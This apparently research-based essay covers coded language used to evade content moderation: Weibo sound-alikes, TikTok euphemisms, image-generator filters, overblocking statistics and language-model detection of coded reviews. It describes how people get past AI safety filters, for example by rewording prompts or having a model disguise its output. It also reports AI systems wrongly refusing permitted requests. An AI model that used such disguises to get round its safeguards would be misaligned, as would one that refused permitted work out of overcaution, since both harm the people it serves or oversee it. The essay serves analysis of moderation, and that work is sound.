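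Other recent work describes much faster change. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Lexical laundering* (2026) followed the spread of antisemitic slang from the forum 4chan to mainstream social media, and concludes that this process produces new terms faster than blocklists can catch them. Its four case studies are small, and two concern neutral words that carried the slang, so they can show how this happens but not the typical speed. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* also describes rapid change, but its example suggests a change over years rather than hours, since K-pop imagery was less common in pro-eating disorder material before the early 2020s.

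These 2026 studies provide more information about how many coded words people use than about how long each one lasts. The Weibo studies from 2012 and 2013 are still the most useful for timings in minutes or hours, although Weibo's moderation may have changed a great deal since then.

### Does turnover follow enforcement?

Differences in enforcement probably explain why the Instagram hashtags and "unalive" changed at different rates. People have to keep inventing substitutes as long as a platform keeps banning them, but can settle on one once it stops.

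In the most direct test of whether restrictions lead users to alter spellings, Stewart and colleagues compared Instagram with Twitter over the same period and found rapid growth in altered spellings only on Instagram. A general fashion for odd spellings should have appeared on both sites, so this is fairly good evidence that Instagram's restrictions mattered. But the two sites had different users, who may also have used hashtags differently.

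In the Weibo topics, too, morphs took over where censorship was heaviest. But the bird flu discussion was censored and had no morphs, while morphs did appear in jokes, which weren't censored. Enforcement seems to make coded words more common, but it doesn't always produce them, and they can appear without it.

That is evidence about how many coded words people use, but turnover also depends on how often they replace them. Banning a word gives people a reason to find one substitute, and they don't need another until the platform bans the first or they believe it has. This would explain why "unalive" has lasted even if TikTok does penalize "kill". It would also mean that turnover can be very low under a strict ban on the original word, as long as moderators ignore the substitute.

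The growth in variants of Instagram's hashtags is harder to explain this way, because it could come from bans on earlier variants, the habits of newcomers, or both.

Zhu and colleagues looked for signs of an arms race on Weibo in 2012, in which cleverer evasion led to stronger censorship and vice versa, and found none. Quick deletion evidently doesn't necessarily lead users to keep inventing new coded words.

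### How much of the time is there a way through?

A simple model shows why the time to detection matters so much. Suppose a platform bans a word, a substitute appears *a* hours later, and moderators ban the substitute *d* hours after that. The cycle then repeats. Each cycle lasts *a* + *d* hours, and people have a working substitute for *d* of them, so the share of the time for which the gap is open is

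*d* / (*a* + *d*).

These numbers are only illustrative. If a substitute takes 6 hours to appear and survives for two weeks (336 hours), the gap is open for 336/342 of the time, or about 98%. If moderators ban each substitute after 6 hours, the gap is open for 6/12 of the time, or 50%. To reduce this to 10%, they would have to ban each one within 40 minutes. If people have the next substitute ready before the ban, as they did in the taxi story, then *a*, the time a substitute takes to appear, is zero and the gap never closes.

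On social media, people also need time to learn the substitute. If that takes 3 hours, a substitute that survives for 6 hours is widely useful for only 3 hours of the 12-hour cycle, or 25%. One that survives for two weeks is still widely useful for about 97% of its cycle. This delay would largely disappear for image generator prompts, because no human audience has to learn the substitute.

Substitutes survive for different lengths of time, but the model still works in the long run if *a* and *d* are averages. A few long-lived substitutes can greatly raise the average survival time. Suppose moderators ban nine substitutes out of ten after 6 hours but miss the tenth for two weeks. The average survival time is 39 hours, so the gap is open for 39/45 of the time, or about 87%. The moderators could truthfully report that they usually catch a new coded word within 6 hours, even though people could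 evade the filter most of the time.

The model also assumes that people use one substitute at a time, when in fact several usually overlap. The gap then closes only when moderators have blocked all of them. If each of *n* substitutes works for a share *p* of the time, independently of the others, at least one works for

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

of the time. With *p* at 50%, two substitutes keep the gap open for 75% of the time, three for 87.5% and five for about 97%. Substitutes are often not independent, though. Three respellings that differ only in their punctuation may all fail on the same day, when a moderator adds one rule that strips punctuation out. If they also return together, having three of them is no better than having one, and the gap is open for 50% of the time.

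## Why not ban every variant?

Moderators could try to close this gap by banning substitutes before anyone uses them, but each ban would also block people who use the same expression innocently. A program can generate thousands of respellings and sound-alikes in seconds, and a blocklist can hold them all. However, the best disguises are common expressions, so banning them would block many innocent uses.

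Banning "unalive" would remove few innocent posts because the word has hardly any other meaning, but banning "accountant" would remove many. In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, Yates (2024) interviewed the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun, who mentioned "accountant" as a code word for "sex worker" that is older than TikTok but spread there. If one post in 500 containing the word used it in this sense, a ban would remove 499 innocent posts for every coded one. A platform that keeps banning coded words will therefore tend to be left with those it can't ban without removing too many innocent posts.

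### What banning sound-alikes would have cost Weibo

In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015), Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert tried to quantify this. They collected 4,441 censored Weibo posts from Freeweibo, a site that tracks what Weibo removes, and identified the words that had probably caused the censorship. They chose 608 posts, each with a different keyword or combination of keywords, and used software to make a second version of each, replacing the keywords with sound-alikes. The software picked at random among sound-alikes made of common characters, so that no single substitute would become popular enough for Weibo to notice and ban.

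The researchers posted both versions on Weibo and checked every minute for 48 hours to see which were still visible.

| | Original posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Published | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually | 31 | 177 |
| Lost when Weibo disabled the account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Weibo published slightly more of the altered posts than of the originals, and the difference was statistically significant. Among the posts it removed individually, the originals lasted an average of 1.3 hours and the altered ones 3.94 hours.

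However, the sound-alikes only delayed removal. After 48 hours, 40.9% of the published originals and 41.5% of the published altered posts were gone, which is not a significant difference. Weibo also individually removed far more altered posts than originals. Most of the missing originals disappeared along with their accounts, and the averages exclude those posts. The 1.3-hour average for originals therefore comes from only 31 posts, which may not be typical.

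Weibo may also have been unusually lenient. The 12 accounts were new and had no followers, and many of the posts were about old events. More than half of the originals survived, although Weibo had censored all of them before. It removed a larger share of the more recent posts, so someone with a large following who wrote about current news would probably have had less time before their posts were removed.

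The researchers paid 22 native Chinese speakers to read the altered posts, with three readers for each post. For 605 of the 608 posts, most readers reported no difficulty understanding the text. But readers correctly guessed all the original keywords in only 30% of readings, and at least half the keywords in 60%, even though the instructions told them to look for sound-alikes. Some readers presumably got the gist without knowing exactly who or what the post was about.

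The researchers then estimated what it would cost Weibo to ban the sound-alikes. They counted how often the sound-alikes of 422 censored keywords appeared in 11.7 million ordinary posts, and found an average of 5,510 matching posts per keyword. Weibo carried about 100 million posts a day, so this scales up to

5,510 × 100 million / 11.7 million ≈ 47,000

false matches per keyword per day. For 422 keywords, that makes about 20 million posts, or 20% of everything on the site.

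Many of these sound-alikes aren't real words, but they still match a lot of innocent text because Chinese is written without spaces and two common characters can easily end up next to each other. Longer strings are much rarer, and the researchers accepted that Weibo could ban every sound-alike of four or more characters with little effect on ordinary users.

The true figure for all 422 keywords could be well above or below 20%. The estimate counts a post more than once if it matches several keywords, which makes it too high. But it also averages over the 20 or so sound-alikes of each keyword, so 47,000 is the number of posts that a single sound-alike would match. Banning all 20 would block about 940,000 posts a day for one keyword, nearly 1% of the site. Whatever the true figure, Weibo could hardly have deleted even a few percent of innocent posts without its users noticing.

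Weibo could instead have paid people to read the matching posts. At 50 posts a minute, one person would need more than 15 hours to read a single keyword's 47,000 daily posts. All 422 keywords would take about 6,600 hours a day, or more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts.

Cheap machine review has changed that part of the estimate. If a language model could check a post for a hundredth of a cent, it could check all 20 million for $2,000 a day. Labour costs, which the researchers hoped would deter censors, would no longer be much of an obstacle.

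Even with a cheap reviewer, each sound-alike would still appear in about 47,000 innocent posts a day. But Weibo could use the list to decide which posts to check, instead of deleting every match. The number of innocent posts deleted would then depend on how often the reviewer was wrong. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 20 million innocent posts matched each day, Weibo would delete 200,000 of them.

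### Why most refusals can be wrong

Image generators have the same problem. Suppose a generator receives 10 million prompts a day, and one in 1,000 is a request for something forbidden. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

The filter correctly blocks 9,500 of the 10,000 forbidden prompts and wrongly blocks 99,900 of the 9,990,000 innocent ones. Only about 9% of its 109,400 blocks are correct.

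In general, if a share *p* of prompts is forbidden, and the filter blocks a share *r* of the forbidden prompts and a share *f* of the innocent ones, the share of blocks that are correct is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If forbidden prompts are rare and the filter catches nearly all of them, about half its blocks are correct when *f*, the share of innocent prompts it blocks, equals *p*, the share of all prompts that are forbidden. In this example, the filter could block no more than about one innocent prompt in 1,000 if at least half its blocks are to be correct.

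The result depends heavily on how common forbidden requests are. If one prompt in 100 were forbidden instead of one in 1,000, 49% of the same filter's refusals would be correct. A company that used equally accurate filters for two concepts could therefore get far more wrong refusals per correct one for the concept people rarely request.

Widening the filter adds more wrong blocks per correct one than the filter's overall average suggests. Suppose the operator adds some everyday words that people have used as code, and the filter now catches 97% of forbidden prompts but wrongly blocks 2% of innocent ones. Each day, it correctly blocks 200 more prompts and wrongly blocks 99,900 more. The original filter blocked about 10 innocent prompts for each forbidden one, while the added words block about 500.

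### How often image generators refuse innocent requests

The 95% in this example is realistic for a strong system. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that the prompt and picture checks together caught 96.1% of forbidden pictures in the standard mode. Whether the 1% is realistic depends almost entirely on which innocent requests you test.

The rate can be far lower on ordinary prompts. *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well people and language models write prompts for image generators, used the language model GPT-5.2 to check 7,200 prompts for unsafe content. It flagged two, or 0.03%, and both were safe. The image generator Flux-Pro refused five prompts, also all safe. If a filter flagged safe prompts as rarely as GPT-5.2 did and still caught 95% of forbidden ones, about 77% of the blocks in the example would be correct. But the benchmark wasn't designed to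 test how much forbidden content the filter would catch.

OpenAI measured both kinds of mistake when it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that the system refused 0.7% of permitted requests on prompts meant to reflect real use. On prompts from outside testers who were trying to break the rules, it refused 14.4% of permitted requests, about 20 times the rate. These requests were probably close to the line between permitted and forbidden, where they are hardest to classify.

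The same tests show that an additional layer can have drawbacks. OpenAI ran them once with only the checks on prompts and pictures, and again with the chat model also able to refuse.

Letting the chat model refuse requests cut the rate of forbidden output from 4.5% to 2.9% on the outside testers' prompts, but raised the rate of wrong refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. It made little difference to either rate on the realistic prompts. The chat model was apparently refusing many requests that only looked harmful.

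Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, built a benchmark for overblocking. They used a language model to write prompts that sound harmful but aren't, such as a request for a Minecraft tutorial on destroying things with fireworks. For most kinds of content, they adapted questions that earlier researchers had written to test chatbots. They then kept only the 4,600 prompts that another AI model often refused. Their main test used a sample of these, along with harmful versions of the same prompts. A harmful prompt counted as handled safely if the system refused it or produced a harmless picture.

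| System | Innocent prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's developer service | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

These rates are high because Cheng and colleagues chose prompts likely to provoke refusals. The rates therefore don't measure how often an ordinary user would be refused. The systems are also a few generations old. The benchmark is more useful for comparing filters.

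In general, systems that handled more harmful prompts safely also refused more innocent ones. The two versions of DALL·E 3 are a good example because they use the same image model. Cheng and colleagues suspect that they also used the same filters, but that OpenAI applied a stricter policy in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT version safely handled 15 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and refused 33 points more of the innocent ones.

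But a better filter can do better on both harmful and innocent prompts. DALL·E 3, used through the developer service, did better than FLUX on harmful prompts and refused about half as many innocent ones. Cheng and colleagues credit its language-model prompt filter; FLUX relied on an image check instead. FLUX refused 86.5% of the innocent prompts that sounded violent, but only 3.0% of those that seemed to involve confidential information about organisations. It also let through most of the harmful prompts about privacy, so the low figure is little evidence that it could tell innocent prompts from harmful ones.

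Some results suggest that the filters reacted more to words than to what the picture would show. In the illegal-activities category, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of innocent prompts and 67% of harmful ones, while FLUX refused 72.5% of innocent prompts and 58.4% of harmful ones. Both refused a prompt for a video-game scene about drug smuggling but accepted a version set in the real world.

Rewording an innocent prompt can sometimes get it past the filter, but the user may not get the picture they wanted. Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword prompts from two categories. In the illegal activities category, the refusal rate of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%. Only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

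An image generator can also change the picture instead of refusing. Ma, Wang and colleagues' 2026 safety report on GPT-5.2 and six other models compared Google's Nano Banana Pro, which tends to turn risky requests into safer pictures, with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, which relies more on refusing outright. On prompts designed to get round the safeguards, Nano Banana Pro scored 54% for safety and Seedream about 20%. Changing the picture looks like a good alternative to banning more words, but a count of refusals would miss cases where an artist asked for something permitted and got a toned-down version.

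Published figures on overblocking are also becoming harder to find. OpenAI published a rate of wrong refusals in 2025, but not for Images 2.0 or, later, Images 2.5. For both, it did publish how much forbidden content got through in its tests.

### Who bears the cost

Wrong refusals mostly affect people whose ordinary subjects are close to forbidden ones, such as the artist who sent DALL·E 3 the same prompt three times and the TikTok creator who lost an educational video about sexual assault.

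Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this with 161 prompts about people and subjects that carry a social stigma. They sent each prompt to five image generators, which blocked 24.17% of the 805 attempts. Midjourney blocked the fewest, and DALL·E 3 in Microsoft's Bing Image Creator blocked the most. Some of these blocks were correct under the companies' own rules, since some prompts asked for artistic nudity. But among the prompts about physical appearance, the generators most often blocked requests for a person with severe acne and for an obese person.

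OpenAI has described a similar problem in its own model. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay from the week of the March 2025 launch, the company's head of model behaviour writes that the model used to refuse requests to make someone in a picture heavier or make their eyes look more Asian. The refusals implied that these features were offensive, though nobody had decided that they were.

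A filter can also affect groups differently even if none of its rules mention them. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) reports that a filter for sexually explicit pictures blocked 4.8% of pictures of feminine-presenting people and 3.1% of pictures of masculine-presenting people. Some of the gap may exist because the image model produced more explicit pictures of women. Even then, it would be unfair to refuse someone who had asked for an ordinary portrait of a woman.

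The evidence from social media is similar but less consistent. Ungless and colleagues describe a 2021 survey by Haimson and colleagues in which Black and trans users reported losing posts that followed the rules and were about their own experiences. Conservative users also reported many removals, but those posts had typically broken rules on hate speech or misinformation.

Ungless and colleagues surveyed British TikTok users and found that disabled people were more likely to report removals, even after allowing for how often they posted on controversial topics. Black and white respondents reported removals at similar rates (11.1% and 12.3%), but Black respondents were more likely to believe that TikTok had suppressed their posts (20%, compared with 12.5% of white respondents). Some groups were small, with only 45 Black respondents, and users can't confirm suppression. TikTok could settle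 the question, but Calhoun told Yates that there are no public statistics on its moderation.

Overblocking may do little harm to the platform itself. Only one person in the British survey gave excessive moderation as a reason for quitting TikTok. This is limited evidence, since only 3% of respondents had quit, but it suggests that people often put up with moderation they consider unfair. If so, a company can't rely on user losses to detect that a filter is too strict.

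### When overblocking may be worth it

For the gravest harms, operators have a good case for accepting many wrong refusals. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generation, it didn't let users edit uploaded photorealistic pictures of children. To enforce this rule, it built a classifier to tell children from adults and tuned it to label unclear cases as children.

In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier correctly labelled 97% of the photorealistic images of children, but 20% of the images it gave that label showed something else. It labelled only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults as adults. The test set had slightly more children than adults, so if most real uploads show adults, a larger share of the "child" labels will be wrong.

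If a filter mistakes a young-looking adult for a child, the adult can't edit a photo, but if it misses a child, somebody could make an abusive picture of a real child. Most people would accept a lot of failed edits to prevent that.

This reasoning can be made more precise. If letting a forbidden request through is *H* times as bad as refusing an innocent one, it makes sense to block a request when the chance that it is forbidden is greater than

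1 / (*H* + 1).

If *H* is 10, the operator should block anything with more than about a 9% chance of being forbidden. If *H* is 1,000, a chance of 0.1% is enough. The wider filter in the earlier example blocked 500 more innocent prompts for each extra forbidden one. That might be reasonable for stopping sexual pictures of children, but would be hard to justify for cartoon gore.

OpenAI argues in its essay that companies tend to overestimate *H* for everything else, because a harmful picture is easy to imagine and nobody sees the jokes, lessons and drawings that people never got to make. It therefore relaxed several rules at the launch, allowing images of adult public figures, who could opt out, and hate symbols in educational settings. It kept stricter limits where minors were involved. OpenAI has a commercial interest in refusing fewer customers, but its point about unseen losses is fair.

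The calculation also assumes that a block prevents the harm. But someone who wants a forbidden picture has a good reason to try another wording, while someone whose innocent request was blocked may give up. If half of the people the wider filter correctly blocks get their picture on a later attempt, the filter refuses 1,000 innocent requests for each forbidden picture it prevents, not 500.

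## Does detecting meaning stop evasion?

A blocklist treats every use of a word alike, so banning an everyday word blocks too many people. Meaning-level detection is meant to distinguish coded uses from innocent ones, and it can sometimes catch a coded word that nobody has listed. Early versions produced lists of suspicious words for moderators to check. Today's language models can often explain a pun, and they stop many coded words, but some messages will get past any filter that relies on the text alone.

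Some Chinese speakers warn each other about a restaurant on Google Maps by writing "newspaper eat". The Mandarin for "not tasty", *bu hao chi*, sounds like *bao chi* when said quickly, and *bao chi* can mean "newspaper eat". The restaurant's owner sees two unrelated English words. Suppose a review site wants to hide complaints about food and has already banned "not tasty".

### Comparing contexts

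An early method lists the expressions whose embeddings are closest to the banned expression's. If "not tasty" is banned, the list should include "newspaper eat", because both would appear near "noodles", "waste of money" and "never again" in restaurant reviews.

This works well for an expression with only one meaning. But if reviewers shortened the code to "newspaper", it would share one embedding with every ordinary use of that word. Suppose the ordinary sense lies at (1, 0), the coded sense lies at (0, 1), and 5% of uses are coded. The shared embedding would then be roughly (0.95, 0.05). Programs usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here the cosine between the shared embedding and the coded sense is

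0.05 / √(0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.05,

so the program would treat the two as almost unrelated.

Early work on Weibo split the problem into noticing that a word is a morph and resolving it, or working out whom it refers to. In 2013, Huang and colleagues published a program for resolving morphs, which compared the contexts of a morph with those of possible targets. *Be Appropriate and Funny* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2014) combined this program with one for noticing morphs to simulate a censor. The paper tested the pair on 151 morphs made by people and 247 made by software, all fairly easy for human readers to understand.

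The simulated censor detected the human-made morphs more often, because its detection program had been trained on human-made morphs, but it was better at resolving the machine-made ones. Zhang and colleagues think the human-made morphs were harder to resolve because they were more implicit. In the full collection, people described the person's characteristics in 74 of 187 morphs, while the software did so in only 50 of 382 and mostly altered the name. An altered name still contains clues to the original, but resolving a description may require knowing what the person looks like or is famous for.

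Noticing a morph also doesn't mean that a censor has found anything forbidden. In a random sample of 548 morphs, only 6.6% served purely to avoid censorship, while 25.9% added humour or made a description more vivid, and 25.3% had mixed purposes.

### Filling in the blank

Newer language models give a word a different embedding in each sentence, which separates its senses. In *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) used BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words. Their program finds posts containing a banned word, blanks the word out, and uses BERT to estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the gap. The program then adds up each word's estimates across all the posts and lists the words with the highest totals.

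Some sentences give too little context to predict the missing word. "The soup was ___, so I left most of it" suggests bad food, but "I went on Tuesday and it was ___" could end in almost anything. The program therefore keeps a post only if a banned word is among BERT's top five predictions for the gap.

Suppose two posts remain. "Newspaper eat" gets estimates of 0.10 and 0.20, for a total of 0.30, and "cold" gets 0.15 and 0.05, for a total of 0.20. "Newspaper eat" ranks first, but "cold" is close behind even though it isn't code for anything. In practice, the program couldn't have suggested "newspaper eat", because it ranks only single words already in BERT's vocabulary.

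The researchers tested the program on forum posts about drugs, weapons and sex. Of its top 20 suggestions for each topic, 45% were known euphemisms for drugs, 45% for weapons and 40% for sex. A method that gave each word a single embedding scored 10%, 30% and 5%. These figures may be too low, since the lists of known euphemisms were incomplete. The researchers checked ten of the supposed mistakes about drugs and found that five were real euphemisms. They couldn't measure how many euphemisms the program missed.

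A second program predicted which banned word each euphemism replaced. Its top prediction was right for 20% of drug terms, 33% of weapon terms and 32% of sexual terms, compared with 3%, 11% and 8% for random guessing. These results were good for 2021, but a moderator would still have had to check every answer. The detection method also produced many false matches in a preliminary test on racial slurs, which people use less precisely than drug names.

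Zhu and colleagues didn't know whether the people in their data were trying to evade moderation or just using their usual slang. They expect the method to be moderately hard to evade, because a writer would have to change the surrounding sentence as well as the word, and readers might then miss the meaning. They had no data to test this.

### Classifying the whole text

A review site can detect a complaint without decoding "newspaper eat" if the rest of the review is obviously negative. A classifier can convert the whole review into an embedding and compare it with reviews that people have labelled. "Newspaper eat, and the waiter was rude" would probably end up near other complaints because of the words "the waiter was rude". If the review contained only the two coded words, the classifier would have much less evidence to use.

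Ng, Feldman and Peng (2020), in *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship*, tested whether wording could predict censorship when a blocklist could not. They collected about 41,000 Weibo posts containing sensitive search terms in late 2018, and compared 952 that Weibo had censored with 952 on the same topics that it hadn't. Their classifier used word embeddings, the kinds of words in each post, its sentiment and its readability.

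The classifier predicted censorship significantly better than 37 people who judged 800 of the posts between them, but those people were right only about 54% of the time. They expected Weibo to censor 23.8% of the posts it had censored and 16.4% of those it had left up. The classifier had also learned from Weibo's past decisions, which may be a poor guide to how Weibo would treat posts about a new scandal.

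Even a classifier that processes the whole sentence can depend too much on particular words. Zhu and colleagues scored sentences with Perspective, Google's automated toxicity detector, before and after replacing the banned words with euphemisms. The average score fell from 0.612 to 0.522 for sentences about sex and from 0.209 to 0.178 for drugs, but hardly changed for weapons (0.235 to 0.232). Changes of this size affect only posts whose scores are already near the threshold. Perspective is also meant to detect toxic comments, so it was unlikely to give high scores to ordinary posts about drugs or weapons.

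### Asking a language model

A site can ask a large language model directly whether a customer is complaining about the food. The model can use the rest of the review and what it has learned about how Chinese characters sound. Its training data may also contain the answer, since news articles explained "newspaper eat" in 2024. A correct answer about a famous code therefore doesn't show that a model could work out a new one.

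The main test of this ability on real reviews is *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, from January 2026. The researchers started with 23 coded reviews that people had shared online, searched a much larger collection for the same expressions, and added any new ones they found to the search. They labelled 7,744 Chinese reviews by hand and found coded language in 900. They then gave five language models a definition and some examples, and had each model decide which reviews were coded.

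In the table, precision is the share of flagged reviews that were coded, and recall is the share of coded reviews that the model flagged. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model scores well only if both are high.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
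| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The three larger systems did much better than the two small ones, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do even better. But precision would be lower on a typical set of reviews, because coded reviews made up 12% of the benchmark but only 0.35% of an earlier sample of restaurant reviews.

The models also had to name the kind of code. These are the F1 scores of the three larger systems.

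| Kind of code | Reviews | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase that sounds like the intended one | 333 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Meaningless characters that sound like the intended phrase | 292 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Latin letters or phonetic symbols | 200 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Emoji | 48 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Apparent gibberish | 47 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
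| Look-alike characters | 34 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Sound-alikes across languages | 7 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Gibberish was the easiest kind to identify, presumably because it doesn't resemble a normal review. "Newspaper eat" belongs to the last category, where the low scores are misleading. All three models correctly labelled all seven reviews, but Gemini and GPT-5-mini also gave that label to well over 100 others. A filter doesn't have to identify the trick as long as it detects the meaning.

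In a better test of understanding, the models guessed how many stars the customer had given. The researchers showed them each coded review as written, with the code replaced by its plain meaning, and with the code blanked out. The table gives the average squared error, so a guess that is off by two stars counts four times as much as a guess that is off by one.

| Model | Code left in | Plain meaning | Code blanked out |
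|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.30 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.90 | 1.27 | 1.60 |

DeepSeek seems to have interpreted most of the codes correctly, since it did as well with them as with the plain meaning and much worse when they were blanked out. GPT-5-mini apparently got little from the codes, since blanking them out made almost no difference, but it could usually identify the customer's mood from everything else. The two small models did better with the codes blanked out, so the codes probably misled them.

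Fillies and colleagues found a similar gap between understanding a code and detecting the message. In their Covid-19 experiment, GPT-4o-mini's success at recovering the original words fell below half at about 0.85 code words per statement, but it didn't miss half the false claims until there were 2.7. With one or two code words, it often failed to decode them but could still recognise the claim. Strict scoring may explain part of the gap, since a recovered word had to match the original almost exactly. The claims were also well known, and a model would have less information to help it recognise an unfamiliar one.

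Detection got significantly worse in all seven models tested as the number of code words increased. GPT-4o-mini missed about 80% of statements with four code words.

### What better models can fix

Evasion can succeed because a code is too new, because it looks like ordinary language, or because no single text contains the whole message. Better models help much more with some of these problems than with others.

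Language models help most with new codes. A model that has never seen "newspaper eat" can still sound it out, and it can often work out an unfamiliar word from several examples of its use. *IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024, define slang from two extremist forums, one white supremacist and one misogynistic. For the misogynistic forum, experts judged 44.7% of the definitions correct when the model was given only the word, and 90.3% when it was also given ten posts that used the word and fuller instructions that named the forum.

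That forum's slang was unusually easy to decode because its members build new words from the same few parts. Of 1,401 slang terms, 570 contained one of seven common parts. When the models had to decide whether a word was slang, the best F1 was 0.80 for this forum and 0.64 for the other. Showing them example posts helped them catch more slang but also led them to flag more ordinary words as slang.

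Extra training on a community's language can also help a conventional classifier. De Kock and colleagues trained one further on millions of forum posts, and its scores on two tests of radical content detection rose by 3.6 and 5.2 points. It improved even when the extra posts came from a group with an unrelated ideology.

But ten examples of a code may not exist. Most of the codes in the restaurant reviews appeared only once, so a filter would have had to interpret each one from its sound and a single review. If two friends privately agree that "nice curtains" means "not tasty", even the sound doesn't help.

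Phrases that are usually innocent cause a different problem because they can be ambiguous. In Chinese, "fried chicken" sounds much like "super", and some reviewers write it to mean "super". "Fried chicken tasty" might therefore mean "super tasty", or it might be about the chicken. A good model can work out the meaning if the review is clearly about noodles, but no model can if the review contains only that phrase.

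Suppose one in 20 people who post exactly those words mean "super". A filter that sees only the text has to treat all 20 posts the same way, so it either misses one coded post or wrongly flags 19. In general, if a share *q* of identical texts is coded, such a filter misclassifies at least the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. Better models can get closer to that limit, but they can't go below it unless the operator has more information, such as the customer's other reviews or the replies from people who understood.

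A message spread over several innocent texts is harder still to catch with a filter that checks each text separately, because the filter can be right about every text and still miss the message. None of the tests above measured this, since the models checked one text at a time. A better model would help only if the operator could tell which texts belonged together and let the model examine them as a group.

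### Is perfect filtering impossible?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that filtering by meaning has limits that better models cannot remove. They discuss chatbots, where a filter checks the user's messages, the model's replies, or both.

Their main proof starts with the reasonable-sounding requirement that a filter banning a message must also ban every disguised version that the recipient can turn back into the original. If our review site bans "not tasty", it must also ban "newspaper eat" for anyone who knows the pun.

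Two people could have agreed that a text the site allows, such as "lovely soup", stands for "not tasty", and the site can't know whether they have. To be sure of meeting the requirement, it must ban "lovely soup" too. The same argument works for every other text, so the filter must either ban everything (*P* = ∅) or allow everything (*P* = Σⁿ), where *P* is the set of texts it permits and Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length *n*.

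The proof assumes that the user may know a disguise the filter doesn't, that the model can apply any disguise the user asks for, and that the filter sees only the model's output. The second assumption is more realistic now than in 2023, when models often made mistakes with complicated instructions, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. If the filter could also see the user's instructions, it might notice the request for a disguise, and the proof would no longer apply.

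Glukhov and colleagues think there is another limit on checking instructions, because a user's instructions can amount to a computer program. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some particular property. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly cover real prompts, which have a maximum length. It also doesn't rule out a method that is right nearly all the time, and virus scanners still catch many viruses despite facing the same theoretical limit.

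A third argument is that someone could ask for several permitted things in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. No filter that judges each conversation separately could prevent this, whether it checks words or meaning. But the person has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a chatbot that supplies the letters of the alphabet has supplied the pieces of every forbidden text, but nobody could use them to write a text they didn't already know. The danger depends on how much the pieces add to what the person knows, which Glukhov and colleagues say has to be judged case by case.

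These arguments rule out a perfect filter under their assumptions. Their weakness in practice is that they require the filter to ban anything that could possibly be a disguise. "Lovely soup" might be a secret complaint, but it almost never is, so a sensible operator would allow it. An operator that accepts some mistakes can choose a threshold, and impossibility proofs don't establish how many mistakes it will make.

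### Raising the cost of evasion

An imperfect filter can be enough if it makes evasion too much trouble. The time, effort or risk that a filter adds without making forbidden content impossible to get is called friction. Glukhov and colleagues accept that machine-learning detectors can make a filter harder to get past, but they would prefer to treat the problem as one of computer security and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

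Suppose each attempt takes *c* minutes and gets past the filter with probability *s*. If the attempts are independent, a person needs 1/*s* of them on average, which takes *c*/*s* minutes. With two-minute attempts, an evader needs about 4 minutes if the filter lets half of them through and about 40 minutes if it lets 5% through. Many people will have given up before 40 minutes have passed.

Penalties for failed attempts add to the effect. If the operator suspends an account after five failures, 97% of people will get past the weaker filter before they are suspended (1 − 0.5⁵), but only 23% will get past the stronger one (1 − 0.95⁵). The operator would need to protect innocent users from that rule, since some of them are also refused repeatedly.

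Filtering by meaning works much less well if people share wordings that get through. One person might spend 40 minutes finding a wording and then give it to 1,000 others, who need two minutes each. The average time is then back to about two minutes until the operator notices. People also learn from each refusal, so their attempts aren't really independent.

On social media, better disguises also mean that fewer readers understand the message. Even the sound-alikes tested on Weibo often left readers unsure which keywords they stood for. A filter that forces people to use stranger codes can therefore limit a message's reach even if it never blocks the message.

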